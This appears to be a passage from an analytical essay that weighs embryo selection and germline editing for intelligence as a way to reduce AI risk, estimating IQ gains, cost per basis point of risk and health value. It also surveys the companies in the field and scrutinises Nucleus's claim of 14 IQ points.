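Existing scores are far weaker. Karavani and colleagues' 2019 calculation in *Cell* gave a gain of 2.5 points for the best of five embryos, which corresponds to a score that explains about 4 per cent of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post on the statistics, puts later scores at 4.9 per cent. It also simulates 100,000 families using the best score that today's kind of genetic study could ever produce, and gets 6 points from ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis using 2016 and 2017 data, has an upper limit of 9 points from ten embryos. By the formula, a gain of 6 points needs a score that explains about 13 per cent of the variation and a gain of 9 needs about 30 per cent, so the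 two analyses differ on how much a perfect study of common variants would explain.

The same uncertainty affects stronger methods. Benson-Tilsen estimates that ten standard deviations of repeated selection would add 50 points, assuming that scores explain about 11 per cent of the variation. If they explain 4.9 per cent, the same selection would add about 33 points.

Real parents would gain less than the formula implies. Some embryos never implant, so a couple may end up with their second or third choice. Most parents also care about disease and other traits, so they do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, as the psychologist Russell Warne and the embryo-selection advocate Jonathan Anomaly discuss in a recorded interview, *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*

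Gains of this size would add very little to the world's supply of exceptional people. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ* (Small 2026) gives $50,000 as the top price for screening. If 100,000 couples each paid that much and gained 6 points, about 470 of their children would score above 145, compared with about 135 without selection. The couples would have spent $5 billion to add about 330 people at that level, or $15 million each. About 11 million people alive now already score that high. For reducing AI risk, only methods that could produce children as able as John von Neumann matter much.

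### What editing might add

Editing could add more than selection because parents would not be limited to variants they already carry. Denecke and Korpan's 2023 essay proposed editing the brains of living adults, while *How to Make Superbabies* concerns embryos. Its main author, who writes as GeneSmith, thinks a laboratory could make perhaps five edits in an embryo during the first day, far too few to affect intelligence much. He would instead edit stem cells in a dish, check them and edit again until they carried dozens or hundreds of changes.

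Stem cells usually lose the ability to form a whole animal once they are grown in a laboratory. In 2023 the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues reported a modified protein, super-SOX, that seems to restore it. About nine times as many stem-cell mice survived to adulthood with super-SOX as with the ordinary protein. If super-SOX works as well in people, a laboratory could put edited cells into a donor embryo, which would supply the placenta. GeneSmith expects intelligence gains of more than one standard deviation even if only half of the child's DNA carries edits.

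Readers of the essay challenged these gains. One calculated that it overstated the effect of editing on IQ by about 50 per cent. The IQ test behind the genetic data was unreliable, which made each variant's effect look smaller than it was, and the reader argued that the essay overcorrected for this. Parents also pass on variants that affect how they raise their children, so part of each variant's apparent effect comes from upbringing, and editing the child would not reproduce that part. In a reply under *How to Make Superbabies*, a co-author accepted that these errors mattered but thought better genetic scores would roughly cancel them out. He conceded that nobody could check this because those scores were unpublished.

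Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. Some variants predict IQ only because people usually inherit them with a neighbouring variant that has the real effect. Parents choosing between embryos can ignore the difference, since an embryo with one variant usually has the other, but editing the wrong one doesn't change IQ. The essay's calculations account for this uncertainty.

The most serious doubt is whether the small effects of hundreds of genetic variants add up. One reader suggested that each helpful variant may move some property of the brain towards its best value, so that a child with all of them would overshoot. The reader was disputing another commenter's claim that the effects of most variants simply add together, for IQ as for many other traits. Researchers' support for that claim is good evidence about people now living, who carry a mixture of helpful and unhelpful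 variants, but weaker evidence about a child with almost none of the unhelpful ones.

Some outsiders are much more pessimistic. Hank Greely, a law professor who has written a book on the future of human reproduction, says in Stanford Law School's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026) that editing genes for intelligence is currently impossible and that a mistake in one gene could be catastrophic.

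| Estimate | Method | Gain per child, in IQ points | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | Best of five embryos, with scores then available | 2.5 | Published modelling |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | Best of ten, with the best possible score | 6 | Blog simulation that uses published data |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Best of ten, upper limit | 9 | Online analysis of published data |
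| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Best of ten, with a nearly perfect score | 11.5 | Published theoretical ceiling |
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | Ten rounds of choosing one in ten | Under 130 | Published theoretical ceiling |
| Benson-Tilsen | Repeated selection of cells in a dish | 50 | Advocate's estimate |
| Benson-Tilsen | Editing adults' brain cells | 30 to 45 at most | Advocate's estimate |
| *How to Make Superbabies* | Many edits in stem cells | More than 15 | Advocates' estimate |

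The smallest gain in the table is the only one published for a method parents can buy. Nobody has produced a child with any of the larger gains.

### What the missing research would cost

GeneSmith's essay is the main source of costs, and he had a financial interest in them because he was raising money for his own company. In February 2025 he thought $8 million would let the company make significant progress towards dozens or hundreds of edits in stem cells, when the record was about ten. Velychko needed $4 million to begin testing super-SOX in marmosets, a small monkey, and GeneSmith had raised about $100,000 for his research. GeneSmith guessed that $1–3 million and a year of work would at least show whether chromosome selection was promising. Chromosome selection would move whole chromosomes from different sperm into the same egg, avoiding much of the difficulty of restoring the right chemical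 marks.

These prices are for experiments and do not show how much sooner enhanced children would be born if a donor paid. GeneSmith gives only one estimate of that kind. After talking to a founder of Ovelle, a company that hopes to make human eggs from stem cells, he thought $50 million could "probably accelerate progress by about a year", though Ovelle was not trying to raise that much. Conception, another company with the same aim, had already raised $38 million, and human eggs made this way are still not available to patients.

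GeneSmith estimates that significant progress on the whole programme would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. He expects gene editing to matter strategically in only 10 to 20 per cent of possible futures, those in which AGI is slow to arrive or a war or disaster delays it. He still calls the expected value high because the cost is so small.

That argument can make enhancement look very cheap by crediting the donor with the whole technology, as if nobody would otherwise develop it. If enhancement matters in 15 per cent of futures, one in five of those would otherwise end in ruin, and the technology has an even chance of working and would halve the risk if it did, then having it lowers the probability of ruin by 75 basis points (15% × 20% × 0.5 × 0.5). At $300 million, that is $4 million per basis point. If the donor's money only makes the technology arrive sooner, she should count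 only the risk that occurs in the years she saves.

### A price per basis point

The calculation below counts only those years. Its inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Input | Illustrative value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time that $10 million saves | 0.1 years | Half of what GeneSmith's $50 million per year implies |
| Yearly risk, f, when the plan would finish | 0.16% (16 basis points) | The Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI, if one arrival in five is ruinous |
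| Chance that the technology works | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Share of the risk that the enhanced cohort removes | 0.5 | Rafe Kennedy's guess |

Kennedy guessed that sufficiently intelligent people would cut existential risk by about 50 per cent, provided that the technology works and that they grow up before humanity has lost control to AI. He gave this figure, which he did not derive, when he donated $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project through its Manifund page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. He said he was relying heavily on Benson-Tilsen for the technical side and had not spent much time looking for flaws in it.

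Multiplying the four inputs gives

0.1 × 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 basis points,

so $10 million removes 0.4 basis points, at a price of $25 million each. With f ten times lower, which is still higher than many short timelines imply, the same grant removes 0.04 basis points and the price is $250 million. The formula assumes that twice as much time saved brings twice the benefit, which is nearly true for a few years. In Benson-Tilsen's model, published as tsvibt, with a 5 per cent yearly risk, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the probability of ruin by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 5 instead of 15 lowers it by 4.2.

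Enhancement costs a quarter of the $100 million bar at $25 million, and two and a half times the bar at $250 million. The bar is too uncertain to tell from either figure whether enhancement is a better or worse buy than another alignment grant. Both figures fall within the range of published estimates for technical safety research, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. The lower figure is about five times the $4–5 million estimate for one congressional campaign.

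Multiplying the inputs also assumes they are independent, and they may not be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 40 per cent chance that AGI's arrival is ruinous, or easy, with no chance of ruin. The average risk is still one in five. If enhanced people could remove only a fifth of the risk in the hard case, the expected benefit would be 2.5 times lower than calculated, and the price would rise to about $63 million. Advocates instead expect enhanced people to help most in the hard case. If they could remove four-fifths of the risk there, the price would fall to about $16 million.

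### The time a grant saves

The other inputs are less uncertain than the time a grant saves. Two of them cannot exceed one, so raising both from 0.5 to 1 would only divide the price by four. Forecasters disagree widely about f, but a donor who has settled on her timelines can calculate it. For the time saved, she has only GeneSmith's guess and no record of similar grants. A $10 million grant could save a year or no time at all.

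She can instead calculate how much time the grant must save to reach the bar. With f at 16 basis points a year, getting the method one year sooner is worth 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, she should pay at most $400 million for that year. A $10 million grant therefore breaks even if it brings the method forward by 0.025 years, or about nine days. If f is a tenth as large, the grant must save about three months.

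| Dates for AGI | f, in basis points a year | The most a donor should pay to save one year |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's 2023 dates, every arrival ruinous | 90 | $2.3 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 16 | $400 million |
| Kokotajlo's one-in-ten chance after 2050, spread over 50 years | 4 | $100 million |
| Median expert's risk divided by ten | 1.6 | $40 million |
| Metaculus, median 2032, steady yearly chance | 0.6 | $15 million |

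Every row of the table except the first uses a one-in-five chance that AGI's arrival would be ruinous. For someone who thinks it would certainly be ruinous, the payments in those rows are five times as large.

GeneSmith's price of $50 million a year would be well worth paying under the median expert's dates, but slightly too high if the risk were a tenth as large. It would also be too high if a donor could find alignment grants at $10 million per basis point, because the median expert's dates would then justify only $40 million a year. Someone who accepts the Metaculus dates, a steady yearly chance and the one-in-five assumption should reject the price.

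GeneSmith's figure also covers only one step of the work. Getting eggs from stem cells a year earlier would save no time if doctors still had to wait for proof that editing is safe.

Developing several routes at once causes the same difficulty. GeneSmith recommends working at the same time on chromosome selection, large-scale editing, and making eggs, sperm and embryos from stem cells. If there are five routes, each with a one-in-five chance of producing a usable method well before the others, then speeding up one of them by a year brings the first usable method forward by only 0.2 years on average. The cost of bringing it forward by a full year rises from $50 million to $250 million. Using the median expert's dates, the price per basis point rises from $12.5 million to about $63 million. Funding that helps every route, such as work on better genetic scores, would avoid this loss.

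The reasoning is hardest to apply to small grants. The Berkeley Genomics Project seeks funding for Benson-Tilsen's salary, contractors and events, and does not run a laboratory. A $100,000 grant breaks even with the median expert's dates if it brings the method forward by about two hours, or if it has a one-in-4,000 chance of bringing it forward by a year. Kennedy's $7,000 had to bring it forward by about nine minutes. A donor can easily believe that a grant meets such a small threshold, but has no way to check. She could as easily believe that a $100,000 fellowship in alignment removes a thousandth of a basis point of risk, which is what the bar requires.

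The project's list of ways it could fail includes strong germline engineering being infeasible for the next 5 to 20 years, which Benson-Tilsen thinks is unlikely, and regulation staying bad or getting worse. If the project fails, he expects the most likely result to be that "nothing especially useful happens". A donor can make the guess less arbitrary by asking a grantee which step currently holds up the first births, who else is working on it, and when they would expect those births with and without the money. Comparing several laboratories' answers would at least show whether the people doing the work agree.

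### Enhanced people who speed up AI

The calculation so far assumes that enhanced people only reduce risk, but some of them would join AI companies and speed up dangerous AI development. If the cohort removes half of the risk through alignment research and better policy but adds a fifth through faster AI development, the net reduction is 0.3 instead of 0.5. That 40 per cent discount raises the price from $25 million to about $42 million per basis point. A 75 per cent discount raises it to the $100 million bar. If faster development adds more risk than the cohort removes, the discount exceeds 100 per cent, and a donor should pay nothing, because the grant makes ruin more likely.

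Kennedy raised this worry himself. He thinks people above some level of intelligence would see for themselves that AI could escape human control, but he does not know where that level is. Von Neumann was probably more intelligent than the founders of the AI-risk field, and Kennedy fears he would have worked on making AI more capable. Most people interested in germline engineering want to create children at most slightly more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Kennedy finds that limit wise for the children's sake, but fears it would make the project less useful for alignment compared with AI development. He adds that enhanced people would not have to discover the danger, because they would only have to judge correctly the arguments others have already published.

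Parents might want to select for conscience as well as ability, but geneticists cannot yet do this well. Personality seems to depend more on combinations of genes than ability does, so scores that add up individual genetic effects predict it poorly. Replying to a reader of *How to Make Superbabies*, a co-author estimated that better predictions would need genetic data from at least a few million people, and said they had not had time to work on this. The reader replied that this resembled AI, where companies press ahead with the easier problem of ability and postpone the harder problem of good intentions.

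Other readers feared that enhanced people might treat everyone else as humans have treated less intelligent animals. A defender answered that about 99 per cent of people are at worst neutral towards others, and that a person cannot rapidly improve and copy himself as an AI might. This is a good reply to the fear that enhanced people would replace humanity, but it does less to answer the worry about AI companies, because a friendly and conscientious engineer can speed up AI as much as anyone.

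The size of the discount depends on why AI has not arrived. If governments have halted frontier development, an enhanced engineer has few legal ways to speed it up, and most of the cohort's effect on AI would come through alignment research and policy. Benson-Tilsen also gives a substantial probability to futures in which nobody slows AI down but AGI proves hard to build. He thinks solving alignment would be urgent in those futures, because each advance in AI methods brings the danger closer. But if AGI is delayed by a lack of ideas, exceptional people at AI companies could supply them, so the discount should be larger than for a halt. Nobody has evidence for a particular figure in either case.

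### Health benefits

Parents and investors mostly want reprogenetics for children's health, and an advocate could add that value to the reduction in AI risk. A donor should count it separately because the benefit and the evidence for it are both of a different kind.

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports the company Herasight's claim that most people gain one to four years of healthy life by using its longevity score to choose among embryos. When the blog's author tried the tool on a set of twenty embryos, the healthiest had a predicted gain of 1.66 years. Herasight also screens for other traits, including height and IQ (Michigan Public, 2026).

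Medical researchers are more cautious. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, classes this kind of screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, with few clinical outcomes. *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), a theoretical study, concluded that screening embryos for diseases that depend on many genes has few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared choosing embryos by breast-cancer score with choosing them by standard embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. The study found no basis for using such scores alone in routine care, and noted that they work less well within families than across the population.

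Editing might do more for health, but estimates of its benefits have proved unreliable. In March 2025, *How to Make Superbabies* cut its predicted gain in life expectancy by two-thirds, because the original figure relied on a misreading of how a genetic study reported its results. It also lowered the predicted benefits for several diseases.

For a rough comparison, suppose 10,000 children a year would be born by the new method and each would gain two healthy years. A $10 million grant that makes the method available 0.1 years sooner lets 1,000 more children benefit. With the same 50% chance that the technology works, the expected gain is 1,000 healthy years, or $10,000 per healthy year.

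| Yearly risk, f | AI-risk column: basis points removed by $10 million | Value at $100 million each | Health column: expected healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 basis points | 0.4 | $40 million | 1,000 |
| 1.6 basis points | 0.04 | $4 million | 1,000 |

The health column is the same in both rows because it hardly depends on when AGI arrives, unless AGI arrives soon enough to cut the children's lives short. The figure would grow if the method became common. It should also include harm to children from editing errors or from unexpected effects of changing many genes at once, but nobody has a good estimate of that harm.

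Charity can buy health far more cheaply. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities save a life, usually a young child's, for roughly $5,000. If that child gains 50 healthy years, each year costs about $100, a hundredth of the price here. The costs would be equal if a million children a year used the new method. A donor who wanted to buy health would choose malaria prevention unless she expected enhancement to become very common. American regulators value a life at $10 million, or perhaps $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. At that rate, the same 1,000 healthy years would be worth about $250 million. Rich parents may value a year of their own child's life similarly, which gives them a strong reason to pay for the method themselves.

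Counting extra benefits only for enhancement would tilt a comparison of AI-risk grants in its favour. There is an argument for counting health, since the children's lives matter whichever budget pays, and ignoring a real benefit could make a donor reject the better of two grants. But she would then have to count the extra benefits of everything else she funds. Alignment research may make ordinary AI products more reliable, and governance work may prevent fraud, but estimates of their cost per basis point leave those benefits out.

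A donor who also gives to health can avoid this by splitting the cost between the two budgets. In the table's second row, the grant is worth $4 million to the AI-risk budget. The health budget could buy 1,000 healthy years elsewhere for $100,000, so it should contribute no more than that. The combined $4.1 million is less than the grant's $10 million cost, so the donor should decline it. In the first row, the AI-risk budget alone would justify the grant, provided that $10 million does save 0.1 years and that the discount for speeding up AI is below 75 per cent. In both rows the health benefits barely affect the decision.

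## Companies and investors since 2023

These technologies mainly offer parents health benefits, which barely affect an AI-risk donor's decision. Since 2023, investors have put tens of millions of dollars into companies that promise those benefits. Some of these companies want to edit the DNA of embryos and have nothing to sell yet. Others already sell a service that ranks the embryos produced in an IVF cycle.

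News coverage often conflates three aims a company may have. The first is to prevent a disease caused by a single faulty gene, such as Huntington's or Tay-Sachs. The second is to predict or raise a child's intelligence, which no single gene determines. The third is to produce people able enough to help control AI, which would take much larger gains in intelligence than any company offers. A laboratory can check whether it has repaired a gene by reading a short stretch of DNA, but nobody can check an embryo's predicted IQ until the child is old enough to take a test.

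Dashes in the table mark gaps in the record.

| Company | Founders | Money raised | Named backers | Stated aim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | – | About $30 million | Sam Altman, Oliver Mulherin, Brian Armstrong | Edit embryos to prevent disease | Doing research in San Francisco |
| Manhattan Genomics | Cathy Tie | – | None disclosed | Edit embryos to prevent disease | Closed |
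| Origin Genomics | Cathy Tie | – | Nicole and Asaf Ezra | Edit embryos to prevent disease | Doing research in New York |
| Bootstrap Bio | Chase Denecke, Ben Korpan | – | Malcolm and Simone Collins | Accounts differ: prevent disease, or raise intelligence | Ceased operations in late 2025 |
| Nucleus Genomics | Kian Sadeghi | More than $32 million | Founders Fund, Seven Seven Six, Balaji Srinivasan | Rank embryos by disease risk and traits, including IQ | Selling |
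| Herasight | – | – | – | Rank embryos by disease risk and traits, including IQ | Selling |
| Orchid | Noor Siddiqui | – | Peter Thiel, through a fellowship for its founder | Screen embryos for disease | Selling |

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Preventive started in 2025 with $30 million, according to Mother Jones. Its reported backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company says it is not trying to produce brilliant babies.

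Cathy Tie left college at 18, with a large grant from the investor Peter Thiel, to build a business that analysed genetic mutations. In 2025 she launched Manhattan Genomics, which did not name its investors. That October it announced its scientific advisers, including a prominent fertility doctor and a pioneer of "three-parent" IVF. The company closed abruptly soon afterwards, according to a news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group.

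Her present company is Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* describes a visit to its New York laboratory. Couples with severe inherited disorders in their families have donated embryos to the company. Its scientists test editing molecules on stem cells from these embryos to see which can safely correct the mutation. They also test editors designed with the help of AI on cells grown from adult skin or blood. Two of Origin's investors, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, also donated embryos. Nucleus Genomics uses the name Origin for some of its disease-prediction models, which are a separate product.

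Neither Preventive nor Origin could legally produce a gene-edited baby in the United States. A trial would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which Congress has barred from considering such experiments. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. She was once married to He Jiankui, the scientist who went to prison after announcing the first gene-edited babies, and she says he has no part in Origin.

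Bootstrap Bio, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan's California company, shut down after a short time, which Denecke told Mother Jones was for lack of funding. According to an item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Bootstrap and Manhattan Genomics blamed money problems and internal conflict, but the item does not specify which company had which problem.

### Which of them mention AI

Of the companies in the table, only Bootstrap Bio had founders who had argued in writing that more intelligent people could help control AI, in a 2023 essay on editing living adults' brains. The company planned to edit embryos instead, and its goal was to prevent serious disease in babies, according to an item from the Center for Genetics and Society. Mother Jones treats the essay as a statement of the company's purpose. Both accounts could be accurate, since a first product that prevents disease is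 easier to defend and might lead to intelligence enhancement.

Malcolm Collins, an early investor in Bootstrap who campaigns with his wife Simone for people to have more children, had a similar motive. He told Mother Jones that humanity must become much more capable or AI will destroy it. Other investors may have had different reasons.

Elsewhere, AI appears mainly as a comparison. When Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, announced its newest models in September 2026, he wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." This suggests that people should keep up with machines, but he did not claim that the children would work on making them safe. Altman wrote in 2017 that superhuman AI and genetic enhancement were both going to happen, and that people might either give way to digital intelligence or merge with it. That was eight years before Preventive's launch, and the company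 does not give this as a reason for its work.

The one company whose founders had made the AI-risk argument ran out of money, while a company that promises only to prevent disease raised $30 million. A donor could see this as a funding gap to fill or as a warning about the people involved and their plan.

### Whether disease is a cover

Some critics think the companies that talk about disease are really after enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who directs therapy development at the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, wrote to Mother Jones that the embryo editors are deceiving themselves and the public, and that their only purpose is "baby improvement". He told NPR much the same. Tie answered that Origin is only interested in helping people have healthy children. While running Manhattan Genomics, she had said that her company would not go beyond preventing disease.

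It is easier to check how many couples need editing to avoid an inherited disease than to check a founder's motives. Nicole Ezra has a mutation that causes bowel growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. Each of her embryos has about an even chance of not inheriting the mutation. If a couple with the same risk had five embryos, the chance that all of them carried the mutation would be about 1 in 32. Otherwise, they could implant an unaffected embryo without editing. Editing is the only way to have an unaffected biological child when every embryo would have the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis.

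Urnov has the stronger case, at least against Tie's argument that hundreds of millions of people have such diseases, because most of them could avoid passing the disease on by screening embryos. But screening doesn't work for everyone. The Ezras went through several rounds of IVF, got one unaffected embryo and lost the pregnancy. There may be few couples like them, but their need is not a pretext. Some parents would also rather repair an affected embryo than discard it.

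Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, makes a more cautious version of the charge. She would not take the founders at their word, because she thinks a lot of the money and influence behind the field comes from people who are ultimately interested in intelligence. Her point would stand even if every founder were sincere. The federal government cannot fund research on embryo editing, so private investors decide where the work goes, and they can replace a founder or change a company's plans.

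Armstrong, one of Preventive's investors, has described plans that go much further than repairing single mutations. He wrote on X about a future clinic that would make thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin cells, screen the resulting embryos, and edit the chosen one's DNA as the client wished. He called this combination the "Gattaca stack", after a film in which genetically selected people rule over everyone else. Altman also backs Conception, which is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*. These investments are consistent with Denbow's suspicion, but someone who wanted only to prevent disease or treat infertility might also make them.

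Other critics accept that the aim is medical but worry about carelessness. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin gives families false hope and could make a mistake that sets the field back. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, fears that unregulated clinics will open in countries with looser rules. Tie says she is moving slowly, with independent oversight.

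### What the Columbia experiment achieved

Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University gave both sides new evidence on 1 June 2026, when it posted a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The laboratory's earlier work on embryo editing had gone badly. Ordinary CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin them, which human embryos do poorly. When Egli's team tried to remove a mutation that can cause blindness in 2020, the embryos repaired the gene properly only about half the time. Some embryos instead lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome (Brown 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*).

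In the new work, Egli's team put base editors into human embryos. A base editor nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter, as Zimmer (2026) explained in *The New York Times*. David Liu of Harvard and his colleagues introduced base editing in 2016, and in 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a dangerous liver disorder.

Palmgren (2026) reports in *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* that base editors changed an A to a G at sites in three genes. PCSK9 affects cholesterol and therefore the risk of heart disease. HBG1 and HBG2 control fetal haemoglobin, the form of the blood's oxygen-carrying protein that a baby makes before birth. Changing these two genes might help prevent sickle-cell disease.

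The editing was efficient, and the team detected no large deletions or abnormal chromosomes at the targeted sites. But many embryos were mosaic, with the intended change in only some cells. The editors also altered DNA at unintended sites. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's own account, *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, emphasizes this damage more than much of the press did.

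*Nature* has since published what appears to be the same research. Centrum.cz's *Vědci opravili gen v lidském embryu*, a Czech news report, says that the editor changed every copy of PCSK9 in some embryos when delivered by a suitable method. Edited embryos grew for several days, to the stage at which a clinic might transfer them. The scientists also found unintended changes near the target and elsewhere, and damaged chromosomes in a few cases.

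Egli told *The New York Times* that his team was not saying clinics would use the technique tomorrow. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the preprint also ends with a caveat about moving the work into the clinic, though it describes the work as a possible step towards heritable editing.

Raising intelligence is harder still because it would take many edits. If each edit came out right in every cell of an embryo 99 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, 100 edits would all come out right in only 37 per cent of embryos. At 95 per cent accuracy, they would all come out right in fewer than 1 per cent. The stem-cell plan in *How to Make Superbabies* avoids much of this problem, because a laboratory could discard the cells with errors. The Columbia result is therefore more useful to a company that wants to repair one mutation than to an advocate who wants to raise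 intelligence by 50 points.

Scientists disagree about where the work will lead. Alexis Komor, a stem-cell scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag", and the magazine reports a wider worry that the United States is becoming more willing to accept editing for enhancement. Brown thinks the fear of a genetic upper class is science fiction, because intelligence and personality depend on many genes. That argument fairly describes what an embryo editor can do now, but it does not address plans to edit stem cells. Nathan Treff, one of Egli's co-authors, works for Nucleus, which now ranks embryos, so the company also has a link to research on changing them.

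### Companies that rank embryos

Sadeghi left the University of Pennsylvania and founded Nucleus in 2021, after a cousin died at 15 from what doctors suspected was an undiagnosed inherited heart disorder. He first sold genetic tests to adults, including one for IQ, and began selling embryo tests in 2025. The June 2025 version cost $5,999, according to *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a Scientific American opinion piece that attacks the company's marketing. Nucleus promised to help parents choose for heart health, intelligence, baldness and left-handedness, among other traits. A woman interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000 and said she wanted a healthy baby.

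Nucleus now also sells predictions before conception. Nucleus Genomics' *Nucleus Upgrades Preview, The First True Glimpse of Your Future Child* (2026) describes a test that uses DNA from a couple's cheek swabs to model up to 100 children they might have, with a range of outcomes for diseases, height and IQ. According to the same announcement, the company has raised more than $32 million in total. Its investors include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and Seven Seven Six, the fund of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian.

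Herasight also predicts IQ, but presents itself as the more careful company. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight said at its 2025 launch that its intelligence score was worth six to nine extra IQ points, and accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions. Much of its published work concerns disease, including the risk scores described in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*. Jonathan Anomaly, its communications director, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's predicted IQ in isolation is "borderline nonsense". He thinks parents should compare serious health risks before they consider IQ.

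Orchid says it does not screen embryos for IQ, though it does screen them for intellectual disability and autism. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* reports that critics have accused the company of helping parents choose embryos for intelligence, which Orchid denies. The article also cites a rival, Heliospect, which advertises a gain of more than six IQ points.

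A disease-only policy is harder to maintain in screening than in editing. An editing company has to decide which gene to change before it starts, but once a screening company has read an embryo's DNA, anyone with the data can calculate any score from it. In 2025 the screening company Genomic Prediction still reported only on health, but its customers could send their raw data to Nucleus for predictions of IQ and other traits. Even if Orchid's denial is accurate, its customers could do something similar if they can obtain their data.

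### The claim of 14 IQ points

Nucleus's latest set of models is called Vitruvian. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) dates Sadeghi's announcement to 18 September, while MeteoWeb's Italian article *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) dates the release to early September. In the announcement, Sadeghi said that the intelligence model could optimise an embryo's DNA "for 14 IQ points", and by November news sites were reporting this as a 14-point boost. Both articles trace the number to the company's white paper and find that it means something other than a 14-point boost.

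The white paper's figure of 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos in a group of ten. Parents who do not look at the scores will on average get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is half the gap, as the white paper states. That is about seven points with ten embryos and about five points with five, which is a more typical number for one IVF cycle.

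The formula for choosing among embryos gives almost the same answer. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. With R² at 0.19 and ten embryos,

15 × √(0.19 ÷ 2) × 1.54 ≈ 7.1 points,

and doubling that gives 14.2. The arithmetic is sound, so the remaining doubt is about the 19 per cent.

Nucleus trained the score on data from about 500,000 people, then tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Because siblings mostly share a home, comparing them with each other largely answers the objection, also raised by the geneticist who wrote the Truthout article, that part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from upbringing.

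Nucleus uses the term IQ for scores on the Biobank's short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Kirkegaard's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that the test has only 13 questions and that the scores of people who took it twice correlated at 0.607. Companies adjust their results upwards to allow for this noise, and the 19 per cent is an adjusted figure. If Nucleus used the same figure of 0.607, its unadjusted result would be about 11.5 per cent, and the gain from ten embryos would fall from seven points to about five and a half. The adjustment is standard practice, but it assumes that a better test would measure the same ability more precisely.

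Herasight's validation study gives some support to the 19 per cent figure. Its score explained 16 per cent of the variation on the Biobank test and about 20 per cent after adjustment, according to Kirkegaard, an enthusiast for embryo selection. It predicted differences between siblings nearly as well as between unrelated people, and Herasight repeated the result with American data. At that accuracy, the formula gives the company's advertised gain of six to nine points when choosing among about six to twenty embryos. Two competitors have therefore reached similar results, though both sell the product and relied heavily on the same database. Herasight's score was also only 64 per cent as strong among black Americans. A similar drop would cut Nucleus's seven points to four and a half.

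Independent estimates are lower. The 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of 2.5 points from five embryos and only about three from ten. It concluded that selection would bring little benefit, as Williams reported in *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical*. Genetic data have improved since then, and a rise in R² from about 4 to 19 per cent would roughly double the gain, as Nucleus claims.

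*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* put the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos at six IQ points, but Nucleus already claims seven. Nucleus also says its score captures about 62 per cent of the effect of common genetic variants, which implies that a perfect score would explain about 31 per cent of the variation in intelligence and add nine points. *Embryo selection*, Gwern's cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, also reached a limit of nine points. The six-point and nine-point ceilings cannot both be right. A test by outside researchers, on siblings whose data the companies have not used, would do more to settle the matter than another company white paper.

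A week before Vitruvian's launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its IVF service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. It found that the company's evidence did not establish this. Nucleus said it would appeal, and as of 6 November, Freedom Bunker had found no decision on the appeal.

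The watchdog and the seven-point average could both be right, because selecting on such a score can raise the average across many families while often picking the wrong embryo in individual families. If the score does account for 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent child about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With ten embryos, the top scorer would usually not be the one with the highest IQ.

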